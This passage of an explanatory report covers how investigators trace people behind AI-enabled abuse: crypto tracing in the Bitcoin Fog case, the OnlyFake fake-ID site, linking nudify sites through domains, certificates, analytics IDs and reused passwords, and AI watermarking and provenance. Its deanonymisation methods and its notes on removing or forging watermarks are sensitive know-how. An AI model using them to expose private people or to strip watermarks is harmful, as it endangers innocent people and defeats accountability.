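The reliability of these methods became a major issue in the case of Roman Sterlingov, whom American prosecutors accused of running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' coins to make them harder to follow. Prosecutors relied partly on Chainalysis's tracing software, Reactor, to decide which addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog.

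The defence asked the judge to exclude the analysis. At a 2023 hearing, a Chainalysis witness could not give a statistical error rate for the company's software and said she was unaware of scientific evidence of its accuracy. An expert from CipherTrace, which sold a competing tracing product, argued for the defence that nobody had properly validated Chainalysis's attributions and that courts should not rely on them. Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute.

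Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence in February 2024. When American courts decide whether to allow expert evidence, they consider the method's known or potential error rate along with other signs of reliability. Moss noted that the rule about addresses spent together was widely accepted, and he gave weight to evidence that investigators had corroborated the software's results. The defence could still challenge the analysis in front of the jury.

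The ruling let jurors hear the evidence, but it didn't establish the software's error rate. Corroboration from past cases is useful, though it probably overstates accuracy if investigators mostly follow up the matches they already trust. It would be better to test the software on addresses whose owners are known from seized wallets, and count both the addresses it misses and the other people's addresses it wrongly includes.

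Prosecutors also had evidence against Sterlingov that depended less on the software. They traced payments connected with the 2011 registration of Bitcoin Fog's website back through several accounts to one in his name at the exchange Mt. Gox. The clusters helped them show that his accounts had received a lot of money from the service. Sterlingov said he had only been a customer. An error in a cluster could have exaggerated how much Bitcoin Fog paid him, but it would not have explained the website payments. The jury convicted him in March 2024, and Moss sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison.

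### Scammers who buy AI tools

Tracing companies now use the same methods to look for customers of abusive AI services. In January 2026, Chainalysis reported that scam operations with blockchain links to AI vendors, such as sellers of face-swapping software, took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for operations without such links.

A payment from a scammer's cluster to a vendor's shows that the two did business, but not what the scammer bought or whether it helped. A large operation can also afford more tools, so its size may explain the purchase rather than result from it.

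The counting method could also produce part of the gap. If Chainalysis recognised one in ten payments to AI vendors, it would find a link for about 88 per cent of the operations that made 20 payments, but only 19 per cent of those that made two. Big operations would then dominate the "AI" group even if small ones used the same tools.

Chainalysis sells tracing software to police forces, banks and exchanges, so a report about scammers that its software can find also serves as advertising. That is a reason to ask for the list of addresses and the rules that connect them to vendors. The underlying payments are public, so a rival or a university could use the list and the rules to repeat the calculation.

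### OnlyFake

Fake identity documents can make a cryptocurrency exchange's customer records unreliable. 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* reported in early 2024 that OnlyFake, a site whose owner called himself John Wick, produced realistic photographs of false identity documents for $15. The reporter, Joseph Cox, used one to pass the identity check at OKX, a large exchange. An investigator who traced coins to an account opened this way could get a court order and receive the name of someone who didn't exist.

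OnlyFake went offline after the article, as 404 Media reported, but it was selling again by the spring. According to Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, which summarises the indictment, undercover FBI agents made five purchases in May and June 2024. They bought a fake New York identity card and driving licence, a fake US passport, a fake passport card and a fake Social Security card. A customer service representative also advised one agent on getting the fakes past exchanges' checks.

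Purchases like these prove what a service sells. They could also have given the FBI a starting point on the ledger, since OnlyFake took only cryptocurrency and the agents knew which address they had paid.

Romania extradited a Ukrainian man, Yurii Nazarenko, to the United States in September 2025. On 26 February 2026 he pleaded guilty in New York to conspiracy to commit fraud with identification documents. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* that he operated and controlled OnlyFake, a site that generated about 10,000 or more fake documents between 2021 and 2024. He agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds.

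At $15 each, 10,000 documents would bring in only $150,000, and it would take 80,000 sales at full price to reach $1.2 million. The 10,000 figure is a minimum, so the site may have sold many more. A rise in the value of the coins could also explain part of the difference.

The prosecutors' announcement summarises the charging papers and lists "John Wick" among Nazarenko's aliases, but it doesn't identify which trace connected the alias to him. The five purchases are stronger evidence of the crime than of who was behind it. eSecurity Planet's *Operator of AI Fake ID Platform Pleads Guilty* adds an allegation that he passed payments through several wallets and deleted emails after the press coverage. This would be evidence that he tried to hide, but it doesn't explain how the FBI found him.

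An exchange account may be the most likely way the FBI identified Nazarenko. *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language article that draws on Cox's later interview with Nazarenko, reports that he cashed out his earnings through an account in his own name. He apparently used his real identity for this account, although he sold fake ones for passing exchanges' checks. If the FBI followed its own payments to that account, the exchange could have named him. But Antipov doesn't say that this happened, or that the detail about the account comes from the charging papers.

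The attribution is secure because Nazarenko admitted the crime in court and, after his release, when he no longer had a plea bargain to protect, told Cox how he had built the site (*The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, 2026). His customers are harder to identify. In February 2024, a panel of United Nations experts wrote to OnlyFake to say that North Korean IT workers had used its documents to get jobs under false names. According to Antipov, Nazarenko refused to hand over the information the panel wanted.

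The charge carried a maximum sentence of 15 years. In June 2026, the judge sentenced Nazarenko to the year he had already spent in jail, Law360 reported in *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. Immigration authorities held him for another two months before deporting him in August.

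## Shared infrastructure and leaked data

Vendors that run several nudify sites often reuse servers, code and email addresses, because setting up each site from scratch takes time. Investigators look for this reuse to work out which sites have the same vendor. Much of the evidence is public, so journalists can collect it without a court order. It rarely includes the vendor's name, which tends to come from an old registration record or a leaked database.

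### How investigators link websites

Each site has a domain name, such as example.com, which its owner rents from a company called a registrar. Public registration records used to show the owner's name, address and phone number, but registrars began hiding most of these details in 2018, when the European Union's data protection law took effect. Companies such as DomainTools sell copies of older records. If somebody registered a hobby site under their own name in 2015 and later used the same email address for a nudify site, an investigator may be able to connect the two.

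The domain name system (DNS) converts a domain name into the IP address of a server. Many sites now use a content-delivery network (CDN), a service such as Cloudflare that receives visitors' requests and passes them to the site's own server. The public then sees only the CDN's address, but an archive of old DNS data may contain the address of the site's own server from before the site started using the CDN.

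That address may still lead only to a hosting company. Criminal IP, which sells a search tool for internet-connected machines, looked up the real server of a deepfake porn site and found that the address belonged to the hosting provider Contabo. Hundreds of unrelated sites can share one server, and a hosting company can reassign a former customer's address to a new customer. A shared address is therefore weak evidence of a link between two sites if they used it at different times.

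A site also needs an encryption certificate, a file browsers use to check that the server is entitled to use the domain name. Public logs list nearly all new certificates. One certificate can cover several domains, and whoever requests it has to show control of them all, so a shared certificate is usually good evidence that the same person or group manages the domains. The main exception is when a content delivery network (CDN) puts unrelated customers' domains on one certificate.

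Many sites contain code that counts visitors or displays ads, and this code includes an identifier for the account that receives the visitor data or ad revenue. Google's older analytics identifiers included the customer's account number, so investigators could connect two sites in one account even if each had its own identifier. The identifiers that replaced them in 2023 don't show the account number, but archived pages may still contain the old ones. On the podcast of Indicator, a publication about digital deception, Bellingcat researcher Kolina Koltai talks to Mantzarlis and Silverman about searching the code of pages saved by the Internet Archive to investigate nudify sites.

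Investigators also compare page code and favicons, the small icons in browser tabs. Identical icon files produce the same hash. A "Sign in with Google" button adds another identifier, because the site's programmer has to register with Google to use it. The button can also help investigators find a user. The maker of Elena's image gave the vendor a disposable email address, but signing in with Google would have left a record of their Google account.

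Most of these links have a common form and a rare one. The table shows how often the common form appears among nudify sites. The login figure comes from Mantzarlis (2025), *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, and the other percentages come from ISD's survey of 181 sites.

| Kind of link | Common form, which says little | Rare form, which can say a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | Same registrar (Namecheap has 36% of sites) | Same phone number or private email address; normally one customer's sites |
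| Hosting and past addresses | Same CDN (Cloudflare serves 58%) | Same private server at the same time; often one customer's sites |
| Encryption certificate | Same issuer (Google issues 58%, Let's Encrypt 31%) | One certificate for both domains; normally one customer's sites, unless a CDN combined them |
| Analytics and advertising | Same tool (51% use Google Tag Manager) | Same account identifier; normally one account holder's sites, unless somebody copied the code |
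| Code and icons | Same free programming tools, which millions of sites use | Same custom icon or unusual coding mistake; often only a few sites |
| Login service | Same service (62% offer Google's) | Same identifier for the registered app; normally one developer's sites |

### Cloudflare and a private analytics identifier

Suppose the site that made Elena's image and another nudify site both use Cloudflare. ISD found Cloudflare on 104 of its 181 sites, so 5,356 of the 16,290 possible pairs share it. Even if every operator used the same CDN for all its sites, the match would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7 (181/104). If one pair in 100 has a common operator, the match raises the probability that these two sites do from 1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent.

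Now suppose the two sites share an analytics identifier that a search finds nowhere else. Assume that sites with the same vendor share an identifier half the time, and unrelated sites one time in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is then 5,000, which raises the probability of a common operator from 1 per cent to about 98 per cent.

The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption, and it would be badly wrong if both sites came from the same template. A programmer who sells ready-made sites may leave a personal analytics identifier in the code, and buyers may not notice. If 40 buyers leave it there, their sites produce 780 matching pairs, even if all the buyers are unrelated. Among sites built from that template, the likelihood ratio is about 1, because unrelated sites match as often as related ones.

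Investigators should look for every site that uses an identifier before they rely on it. If they find 400 sites, a template is a likely explanation. A court order to the analytics company might then produce the programmer's name instead of the vendor's.

### Two surveys of the nudify market

Mantzarlis's July 2025 article in Indicator reports on a study led by the researcher Santiago Lakatos. The team reviewed 85 nudify sites by hand, inspected their source code and collected more data through outside services. Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and 53 used Google's login. The team estimated that the market was worth up to $36 million a year. Indicator also received a threat of a lawsuit in the United Arab Emirates over the team's work.

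These counts help identify companies that could withdraw their services, but they are weak evidence of how many vendors there are. One vendor might run 20 of the 62 sites, or each site might have a different vendor. Some of the sites took card payments through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. That is a better lead than Cloudflare, because far fewer sites are likely to use it, but an intermediary can work for vendors who don't know one another.

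ISD tried to group the sites it found. Its researchers searched Google, Bing and Yahoo, followed links from the results, collected more links from social media, and checked by hand that each site offered sexualised images. In March 2026 they ran an automated survey of the sites' registration, DNS, certificate and other technical data. They then examined 28 busy sites by hand.

The automated survey got a successful response from only 154 of the 181 sites, which affects some of the percentages. ISD found Google Tag Manager on 93 sites, or 51 per cent of the full sample, but finding the tag usually requires the site to load. Among sites that loaded, the share was probably about 60 per cent.

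After closer examination, ISD reports at least 12 groups of sites with matching icons, five groups with shared IP addresses, five matches between contact email addresses and three between terms of service. These can't be added up to make 25 vendors, because the same sites may appear in several groups. ISD concludes that there are fewer vendors than the number of domains suggests, which is probably right, though some of the evidence is much stronger than the rest.

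The shared email addresses are among the best evidence that the sites are connected, because a vendor that listed a stranger's support address would send its customers' complaints to that stranger. ISD also found a site whose pricing page redirected buyers to another site. The redirect was presumably deliberate, so the two sites probably have a business relationship, though one might be the other's reseller.

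ISD also counts ten domains that share one IP address at Vercel. Vercel uses the same addresses for many unrelated customers, so this match shows little more than that all ten use Vercel, as do 28 sites in the sample. ISD describes another nine domains that share both an IP address and an icon. These nine are more likely to share an operator, although a company that builds and hosts sites for clients could produce the same pattern.

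The matching icons may have an innocent explanation too. ISD says the most common combination of tools in its sample includes Next.js, a free framework for building websites. New Next.js projects can come with a default icon, so sites built by different programmers who never replaced it would have identical icon hashes. ISD doesn't say whether it excluded default icons. It could check by counting how many ordinary websites have each icon.

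ISD's method of finding sites may also make the market look more concentrated than it is. Vendors likely link their own sites to one another, so following links would tend to turn up several sites from the same vendor.

Ownership remained mostly hidden. ISD found the names of 14 companies in terms of service and at the bottom of web pages, registered in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. But a vendor can print a company's name without permission, as in ClothOff's case. ISD doesn't name the people who control the groups of sites it identified.

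### Affiliates, site kits and sold domains

Affiliates are independent promoters who earn a commission for bringing customers to a vendor. At least 12 of the sites in ISD's survey had pages for affiliates. The operators of one programme claimed to have paid out more than $2.6 million, with commissions of up to 40 per cent of revenue. If that is true, its affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales.

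A vendor can give all its affiliates the same banners and text, so identical promotions don't necessarily come from one person. ISD found 77 posts on X with the same set of hashtags, and more than 600 identical advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. ISD says the hashtags suggest some coordination, or at least a shared promotional playbook.

An affiliate's link usually contains a code so that the vendor knows whom to pay. If two promotional sites use the same code, the same affiliate probably earns money from both, but the code doesn't show that the affiliate runs the nudify service. An investigator who obtained the vendor's records could look up where the commission went.

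Site kits can make sites run by different people look like one operation. A supplier can build a nudify site, host it and generate the images, while a client chooses the brand name and finds customers. All the clients' sites might then have the same server, code, icon and payment page. A kit could also explain the similar layouts of the services that Bellingcat linked to ClothOff. Finding a common supplier is still useful, since it may have records from every client's site.

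Domains also change hands. ClothOff reportedly bought ten competing services, so an old registration record for one of them might name someone who has since left the business. If nobody renews a domain, a stranger can register it. When the deepfake site MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, its owners posted a notice saying that the domain would eventually expire and that they were not responsible for its future use (quoted in 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*). Investigators therefore have to show that a suspect controlled a domain when the abuse took place.

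### Following reused passwords

People often use the same password on several services. If thieves publish data stolen from those services, an investigator can search it for other accounts with the same password and may find one in the owner's real name.

The journalist Brian Krebs used this method in a case unrelated to AI, to try to identify a person known online as "Dort" (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). The breach-tracking company Constella Intelligence found that the password for one email address appeared with only one other address, which contained a person's first name and surname. In 2015, somebody had used that second address, the same name and an Ottawa phone number to register several domains related to the video game Minecraft.

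The second address also belonged to an account on a hacking forum. Searching for that account's password produced two more addresses. One was at the domain of Ottawa's school district. The other was the original Gmail address with the dots in different places, which is the same inbox because Gmail ignores dots.

A shared password is strong evidence that two accounts have the same owner only if the password is rare. If 100,000 people in a database chose "football1", two accounts that use it probably have different owners. A long random password that appears with only two addresses among billions of records almost certainly came from one person, or from two people who shared access. A thief may also have taken over one account and changed its password.

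Returning to the original inbox matters because a second route to the same person can make up for weak links in the first. If each route has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 4 per cent of the time, and even then they would rarely lead to the same wrong person.

Krebs also had an anonymous post from 2020 that gave Dort's date of birth as August 2003, which matched the digits "803" in the second email address. The post would be useful confirmation if its author knew Dort personally, but not if the author found the address in the same leaked data and guessed the date from it.

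### How journalists identified an administrator of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes hosted fake pornography of real people from 2018 to 2025, and its forum let users pay others to make videos of people they chose. On 7 May 2025, the Canadian broadcaster CBC, Bellingcat and the Danish outlets Politiken and TjekDet named David Do, a hospital pharmacist in the Toronto area, as a key figure behind the site. They identified him by combining leaked data with reused email addresses and other records. Bellingcat (2025) says an online footprint going back years connected several personas to Do.

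Accounts built up over several years are harder to explain as a coincidence than one matching username. But they don't show how many other people had access to the administrator's account or who received the site's income. The journalists describe Do as a "key" or "major" figure, which leaves open the possibility that others helped run the site.

Others had investigated him earlier. The research company Sidenty says it identified Do in March 2024. According to 404 Media, *Der Spiegel* said in January 2025 that it had identified the person behind the site as a 36-year-old hospital worker in Toronto. The agreement is reassuring, but the investigators may have searched some of the same leaks, in which case a single false record could have misled all of them.

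Do gave the reporters no substantive answer to the evidence. He had reduced his social media presence after the Dutch newspaper *Algemeen Dagblad* contacted him in 2024, but this is weak evidence because an innocent person facing such an accusation might do the same.

The site closed on 4 May 2025, three days before the joint investigation appeared. The reasons given in its closing notice were the loss of data and of a "critical service provider". Bellingcat thinks the closure was probably related to its investigation, because it came soon after the reporters approached Do. If he closed the site in response, that would be good evidence that he controlled it, but the timing is much weaker evidence of that if a provider really did cut the site off.

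Do's professional regulator, the Ontario College of Pharmacists, has since brought a disciplinary case against him. *Hearing 4539 for Do, David* alleges that he "operated and/or posted to" MrDeepFakes between about January 2018 and May 2025. That wording could mean running the site or only posting to it, which is far less serious. The notice lists the hearing dates as still to be announced, so the claim remains an allegation.

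### Problems with leaked databases

Leaked databases are usually stolen, and most of the people in them have done nothing wrong. KrebsOnSecurity's *LeakedSource Owner Quit Ashley Madison a Month Before 2015 Hack* (2023) describes a Canadian company that pleaded guilty in 2019 to running LeakedSource, a service that sold access to billions of passwords and other records from data breaches. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported that many of the databases LeakedSource sold may also have exposed its main owner.

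Investigators who buy data from thieves give them a reason to steal more. Breach-tracking companies offer a more respectable way to search similar material, but the people whose data is searched still haven't agreed to it. Tracing one suspect can also expose information unrelated to the case. In the Dort case, for example, the Minecraft registrations belonged to a child of 11 or 12, if the birth date was right.

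Someone's email address can appear in a leak without that person having used the service. Have I Been Pwned's *BreachForums (2025) Data Breach* reports that a leak from the hacking forum BreachForums exposed about 672,000 email addresses, of which 324,000 were in the table of registered users. The other roughly 348,000 appeared elsewhere, including in forum posts and private messages, and some may have belonged to victims of other breaches. An investigator who assumed that every address belonged to a forum member could be wrong about more than half of them.

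An email address in a leaked table of users may not belong to the person who opened the account. Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, let customers sign up without proving that they owned the email address they gave. An address in the records that hackers leaked in 2015 was therefore poor evidence that its owner had joined.

Old data can also reappear with a new label. During the coronavirus pandemic, somebody circulated about 25,000 supposed email addresses and passwords from the World Health Organization, the Gates Foundation and other organisations. Gizmodo reported that SITE Intelligence Group, which monitors extremists online, had concluded that the list came from a larger 2016 release of hacked data. An investigator who believed the new label could be wrong about both the source and the date of a password.

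Courts can admit leaked data even if it was stolen. In the United States, the rule that excludes illegally obtained evidence generally applies only when the government, or someone acting for it, carried out the search. Prosecutors still have to show that a record is genuine, which is difficult if the thief is unknown and many people have copied or edited the file.

A leak is therefore more useful as a lead. If it suggests that one person owns two accounts, police can ask a court to order both providers to supply the original sign-up details and login history. Journalists can't compel companies to do this, so they have to look for confirmation in sources such as archived pages and old registration records.

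## Watermarks and metadata that identify a source

Investigators usually have to look beyond the abusive output to account records, payments and server data. Watermarks and provenance metadata are part of the file, so they can help even when nobody knows where the file came from. But the marks AI companies now widely use tend to identify the company or its model, not the person who gave the instruction.

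### What a mark can identify

| What the mark identifies | What an investigator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI content in general | An AI system made or changed the file | The minimum that EU law requires |
| A provider or model | Which company to ask for records | The watermark in an image from ChatGPT |
| One particular output | Which record to look up, if the provider kept it | The unique identifier that California law requires |
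| A user | Which account made the request | Research designs that give each user a different watermark |

The best-known watermark is SynthID, from Google DeepMind. For images, one neural network makes slight changes to the pixels, and a second scores how likely it is that the mark is present. The second network can also read a hidden message, called the payload. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

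The version that Google supplies to partners has a payload of 136 bits. Since 33 bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a different number, the payload has ample room for an account number. Gowal and colleagues explain that payloads must distinguish between customers when several companies use the same watermarking service. They don't report giving each consumer account its own payload.

OpenAI adds SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, and since July 2026 to audio. Anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's verification page to check for the watermark. OpenAI warns that the page does not identify who created the content, but this does not rule out a code in the watermark that only OpenAI can read. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's text watermark does not encode the customer's identity, prompts or conversation metadata.

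The main standard for metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A C2PA record can show which tool made a file and when. The company that provides the tool, not its customer, normally signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature. A valid signature is strong evidence that the company issued the record for that exact file. Creators can choose to add their names, but an abuser is unlikely to do so.

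This metadata is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, screenshots, resizing and file format changes among the causes. A watermark can survive some of these but holds less information than metadata, so OpenAI uses both for images.

In October 2026, Google opened its detector to the public. The detector looks for marks from Google and its industry partners (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It covers four companies, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), so a file without a mark could still come from any other company's model. Google deletes each upload after giving the result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours. Elena could therefore check the fake image of herself without leaving a permanent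 copy with Google.

### From the mark to the account

A mark that names only the provider can still lead to a user if the provider searches its logs. Suppose Elena's image has C2PA metadata that gives the time of creation to the second, and the company named in it makes ten million images a day. About 116 of those would date from the same second, and the company could compare them with Elena's if it kept copies.

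A company could also keep a fingerprint of each image, a short numerical summary that changes little when someone crops or compresses the picture. Gowal and colleagues describe storing fingerprints in an internal database and searching it for similar ones. They warn that false matches increase with the size of the database, so a company may need to delete old entries. If an unrelated image matches one time in 10,000, searching a day's output of about 10 million images would produce about 1,000 false matches. If the company knows the second when the image was generated, searching only the 116 images from that second would produce an average of about 0.01 false matches.

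Neither search leads to an account unless the company stored the account number with the image or fingerprint. Google's paper doesn't say whether Google does this. A unique identifier in the metadata would make the search much simpler because the company could look it up directly, but the company would still need a record connecting the identifier to an account.

Even then, the account may belong to an app that made the request for one of its own users. Since most nudify tools use downloadable models, an image like Elena's may have no mark from any large provider.

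### A different watermark for every user

Film studios have long used watermarks to trace leaks. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) explains that a mark specific to each distributed copy can identify the person or company that received it. Researchers have also designed marks that let a studio work out the cinema and seat from which someone recorded a film.

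*Watermark-Based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to AI services. When a customer signs up, the service assigns them a string of, say, 64 bits and stores it in a database. It then hides that string in every image the customer generates. If the service later receives a suspicious image, a decoder extracts 64 bits from it. The service compares these with every customer's string and picks the customer whose string matches in the most positions. If even the best match is below a set threshold, it names nobody.

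The company needs a threshold because the decoder always produces 64 bits, even from a holiday photo with no watermark, and some customer's string will always be the closest. Suppose each bit decoded from an unmarked image is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and doesn't depend on the other bits. The number of bits that agree with one user's string then behaves like the number of heads in 64 coin tosses. For a string of *n* bits and a threshold of *t*, the chance of a false match with that user is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

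**P(false match) = [C(n, t) + C(n, t + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ**

C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose *t* positions out of *n*. With 64 bits and a threshold of 56, about 5.1 billion of the 18 billion billion possible strings are close enough to the user's. The probability is therefore about 2.8 in 10 billion.

With a million users, an unmarked image has about a 2.8 in 10,000 chance of matching one of them. If police sent the company 10,000 unmarked images, about three would match an innocent user.

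The choice of strings also matters, because users with similar strings are hard to tell apart. When Jiang and colleagues picked 100,000 strings at random, the most similar pair agreed in 56 of 64 positions. An algorithm that looks for dissimilar strings reduced this to 47, so any two users' strings differed in at least 17 positions. A decoded string that differs from one user's in eight positions or fewer must then differ from everyone else's in at least nine, so only one user can reach the threshold of 56 matching positions.

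### When the bits are not random

The figure of 2.8 in 10 billion depends on the assumption that unrelated images decode to random bits. Gowal and colleagues say this assumption is usually wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that some bits decoded from unmarked images were more often 1 than 0, or the reverse.

If each bit has a 55 per cent chance of agreeing with a user's string instead of 50 per cent, the chance that an unmarked image matches one of a million users rises from 0.028 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. Jiang and colleagues allow for a bias of this size in a calculation for 100 million users. They require at least 58 of the 64 bits to agree, rather than 56, but still can't guarantee a false-match rate below 6 per cent. With perfectly random bits, the rate would be about 0.05 per cent.

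The 6 per cent is an upper limit, and the rates in the smaller experiments were much lower. If the company chooses users' strings at random, the biases also tend to cancel out, because a random string is no more likely to resemble one pattern than another. But this protects users only on average. If the decoder often produces much the same pattern from unmarked images, a user whose string happens to resemble that pattern could be falsely matched repeatedly.

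Google compares an image's score with the scores of a reference set of unmarked images, so it doesn't have to assume that the bits are random. The size of that set limits how low a false-match rate the test can demonstrate. The set also has to resemble the images the company receives.

### Accuracy before and after editing

Jiang and colleagues tested three watermarking methods on images from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL·E 2. In most of the tests, they simulated 100,000 users and marked 100 images for each. The methods traced more than 94 per cent of every user's unedited images to the right account, and the rate was below 98 per cent for fewer than one user in 1,000. In a test of one method with a million users, average accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent.

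Several images from the same user make the result more reliable. For one method, combining the results by majority vote raised average accuracy from 99.8 per cent to almost exactly 100 per cent. But the investigator needs separate evidence that the same person made the images, such as a single account that posted them all.

Accuracy remained high after moderate compression, blurring, added noise and changes in brightness, but fell sharply when JPEG quality was set below 40 out of 100. The drop is sudden, even though bits are lost gradually, because a match requires a minimum number of bits to agree. Suppose at least 56 of 64 bits must agree. If the decoder gets 99 per cent of the bits right, the correct user almost always passes. At 90 per cent, the user passes about 81 per cent of the time, and at 80 per cent, only about 8 per cent.

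The test for false matches was less demanding. It used 1,000 unmarked images, so even if none had matched, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.3 per cent. They were also only 128 pixels square, much smaller than the images people usually share.

Google's 2025 tests used larger images and a wider range of edits. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 kinds of change to 10,000 photographs, including cropping, rotation, filters and added text. When set to flag one unmarked image in 1,000, the detector found the mark in 99.98 per cent of the edited images on average. The next best system tested found it in 90.62 per cent.

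The payload was a little more fragile than the mark. On average, the decoder read 99.59 per cent of the payload's 136 bits correctly, leaving about half a bit wrong. After the harshest combinations of edits, it read 89.46 per cent correctly, leaving about 14 bits wrong. An exact lookup would then fail, but a search for the closest match could still find the right user. If unrelated strings are random, the chance that any of a billion other users would match as closely is less than one in a trillion. Google tested whether the payload survived but did not test whether it led to the right account.

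### Identities in text

A language model generates text one token at a time, selecting each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A text watermark uses a secret key to tilt these selections slightly toward certain tokens. Someone with the key can then check whether a passage contains more of those tokens than chance would explain. Ren and colleagues note that this is difficult when the text is predictable, such as the answer to a question about the capital of France, because there are few plausible tokens to select from.

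Even when several tokens could come next, the detector needs enough text to distinguish the watermark from chance. Suppose the key favours half the candidate tokens, and the watermark raises their share of the text from 50 to 60 per cent. In 20 tokens, that means 12 favoured tokens instead of 10, which often happens by chance. In 1,000 tokens, it means 600 instead of 500, which almost never happens by chance.

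OpenAI announced a text watermark for the EU on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. With a target of falsely flagging 1 per cent of unmarked passages, the detector finds the mark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages (roughly 150 English words). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that this falls to 17 per cent if someone changes a quarter of the words. These rates are for finding a mark, not identifying a user, and a 1 per cent false-match rate would be far too high for a search of a million accounts.

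*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) shows how to encode a user's identity with simple watermarks. Giving each of a million users a unique number takes 20 bits. For each bit, the company creates two secret keys, one for 0 and one for 1. As the model generates text, the company marks different parts of it with the keys that spell out the user's number. The detector checks the text for both keys for each bit and reconstructs the number from the keys it finds.

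The text must be long enough to contain evidence for all 20 bits. An excerpt too short to identify the user can still show that the model wrote it. As a rough illustration, if each bit needed its own 200 tokens, the whole identity would take 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words. If the detector found each bit 80 per cent of the time, it would recover all 20 only about 1 per cent of the time. Error correction would help a lot, but most abusive posts would still be too short.

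Several messages provide more evidence of their source than a single message does. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a romance scammer who uses a chatbot to write to victims. A platform that detects the watermark can ban the bot, but the scammer can move to another platform. If the messages together identify the scammer's account, the AI company can cut off the scammer's access to the model. Earlier proofs covered only a single response to a single prompt, but Cohen and colleagues' guarantee still applies when someone sends many prompts and assembles text from the answers.

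Other methods can fit an identity into less text. Jiang and colleagues tested one that uses a neural network to alter finished text, hiding 64 bits in passages of about 250 words. Attribution fell almost to zero when software paraphrased the passages. Training the decoder on paraphrased text made it more robust.

### When several users combine their outputs

Two people who mix their outputs can create a mark that belongs to neither of them. Suppose Ana's mark is 0011 and Ben's is 0101. The marks differ only in the middle two positions, so a text that combines their outputs could carry 0111. If that is Carla's mark, a search for the closest match would wrongly identify her as the source.

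Cohen and colleagues solve this with fingerprinting codes, which were designed for problems like leaked films. A distributor might send each reviewer a different version of a film, with one letter of a secret code in each scene. Reviewers who swap scenes can produce a version that nobody received. A fingerprinting code uses longer strings of letters, chosen so that the distributor can still identify at least one of them, with only a tiny chance of accusing an innocent reviewer.

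The guarantee applies only up to a chosen number of collaborators, and tracing may identify just one of them. The guarantee also requires much more text. The amount grows in proportion to c² × (log c)² × log n, where *n* is the number of users and *c* is the number of collaborators. Going from a million users to a billion increases it by only half, but going from two collaborators to four multiplies it by 16. These growth rates come from a proof and can't be used to work out how many words a working system would need.

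The person identified may have had little to do with the abuse. If three colleagues use ChatGPT to write a report and one adds a threat, the watermark might lead to one of the other two. Investigators would still have to find out who wrote which part.

### Removal and forgery

Jiang and colleagues report that someone with full access to a watermark's decoder can reduce detection and attribution to zero without visibly harming the image, while removing the watermark with limited access tends to cause obvious damage. They also found that a forgery technique that works against several other watermarks failed on all 1,000 test images for each of three more recent designs.

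Forgery is a bigger problem when marks are used to accuse users than when they are used to label content. Adding a false "AI-made" mark to a genuine photograph may lead viewers to dismiss it, while adding a particular user's mark to an abusive image may make an innocent person a suspect.

The possibility of forgery also limits how strong the evidence can be. With 64 random bits and a threshold of 56 matching bits, a match that almost always occurs when the user is responsible has a likelihood ratio of about 3.6 billion. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that somebody has forged an innocent user's mark on the image, the ratio falls to about a million. Adding more bits would make coincidences even rarer but would not raise this limit. Stolen accounts have a similar effect, since the service would put the owner's genuine watermark on the thief's images.

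One forgery technique's failure doesn't establish a one-in-a-million rate. Gowal and colleagues propose requiring an image both to carry the right payload and to resemble a fingerprint in the company's database. If a forger put Elena's classmate's mark on an image from another service, the image would then fail the fingerprint test. This works only while the company keeps the fingerprint.

C2PA signatures protect against forgery better than watermarks do because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, changing a single pixel invalidates them. This also makes them poor at surviving ordinary edits. A company could use both, treating a watermark as a lead and a valid signature as stronger evidence of which service made the file.

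### What labelling laws require

The EU, China, California and India now require some AI companies to put machine-readable marks in what their systems produce. None of these laws requires the mark to contain the user's name.

| Place | Main date of application | What the mark has to identify |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | That AI generated or altered the content |
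| China | 1 September 2025 | That the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a number for the content |
| California | 2 August 2026 | The provider, the name and version of the AI system, the date and time, and a unique identifier |
| India | 20 February 2026 | The service's computer system, including through a unique identifier, where technically feasible |

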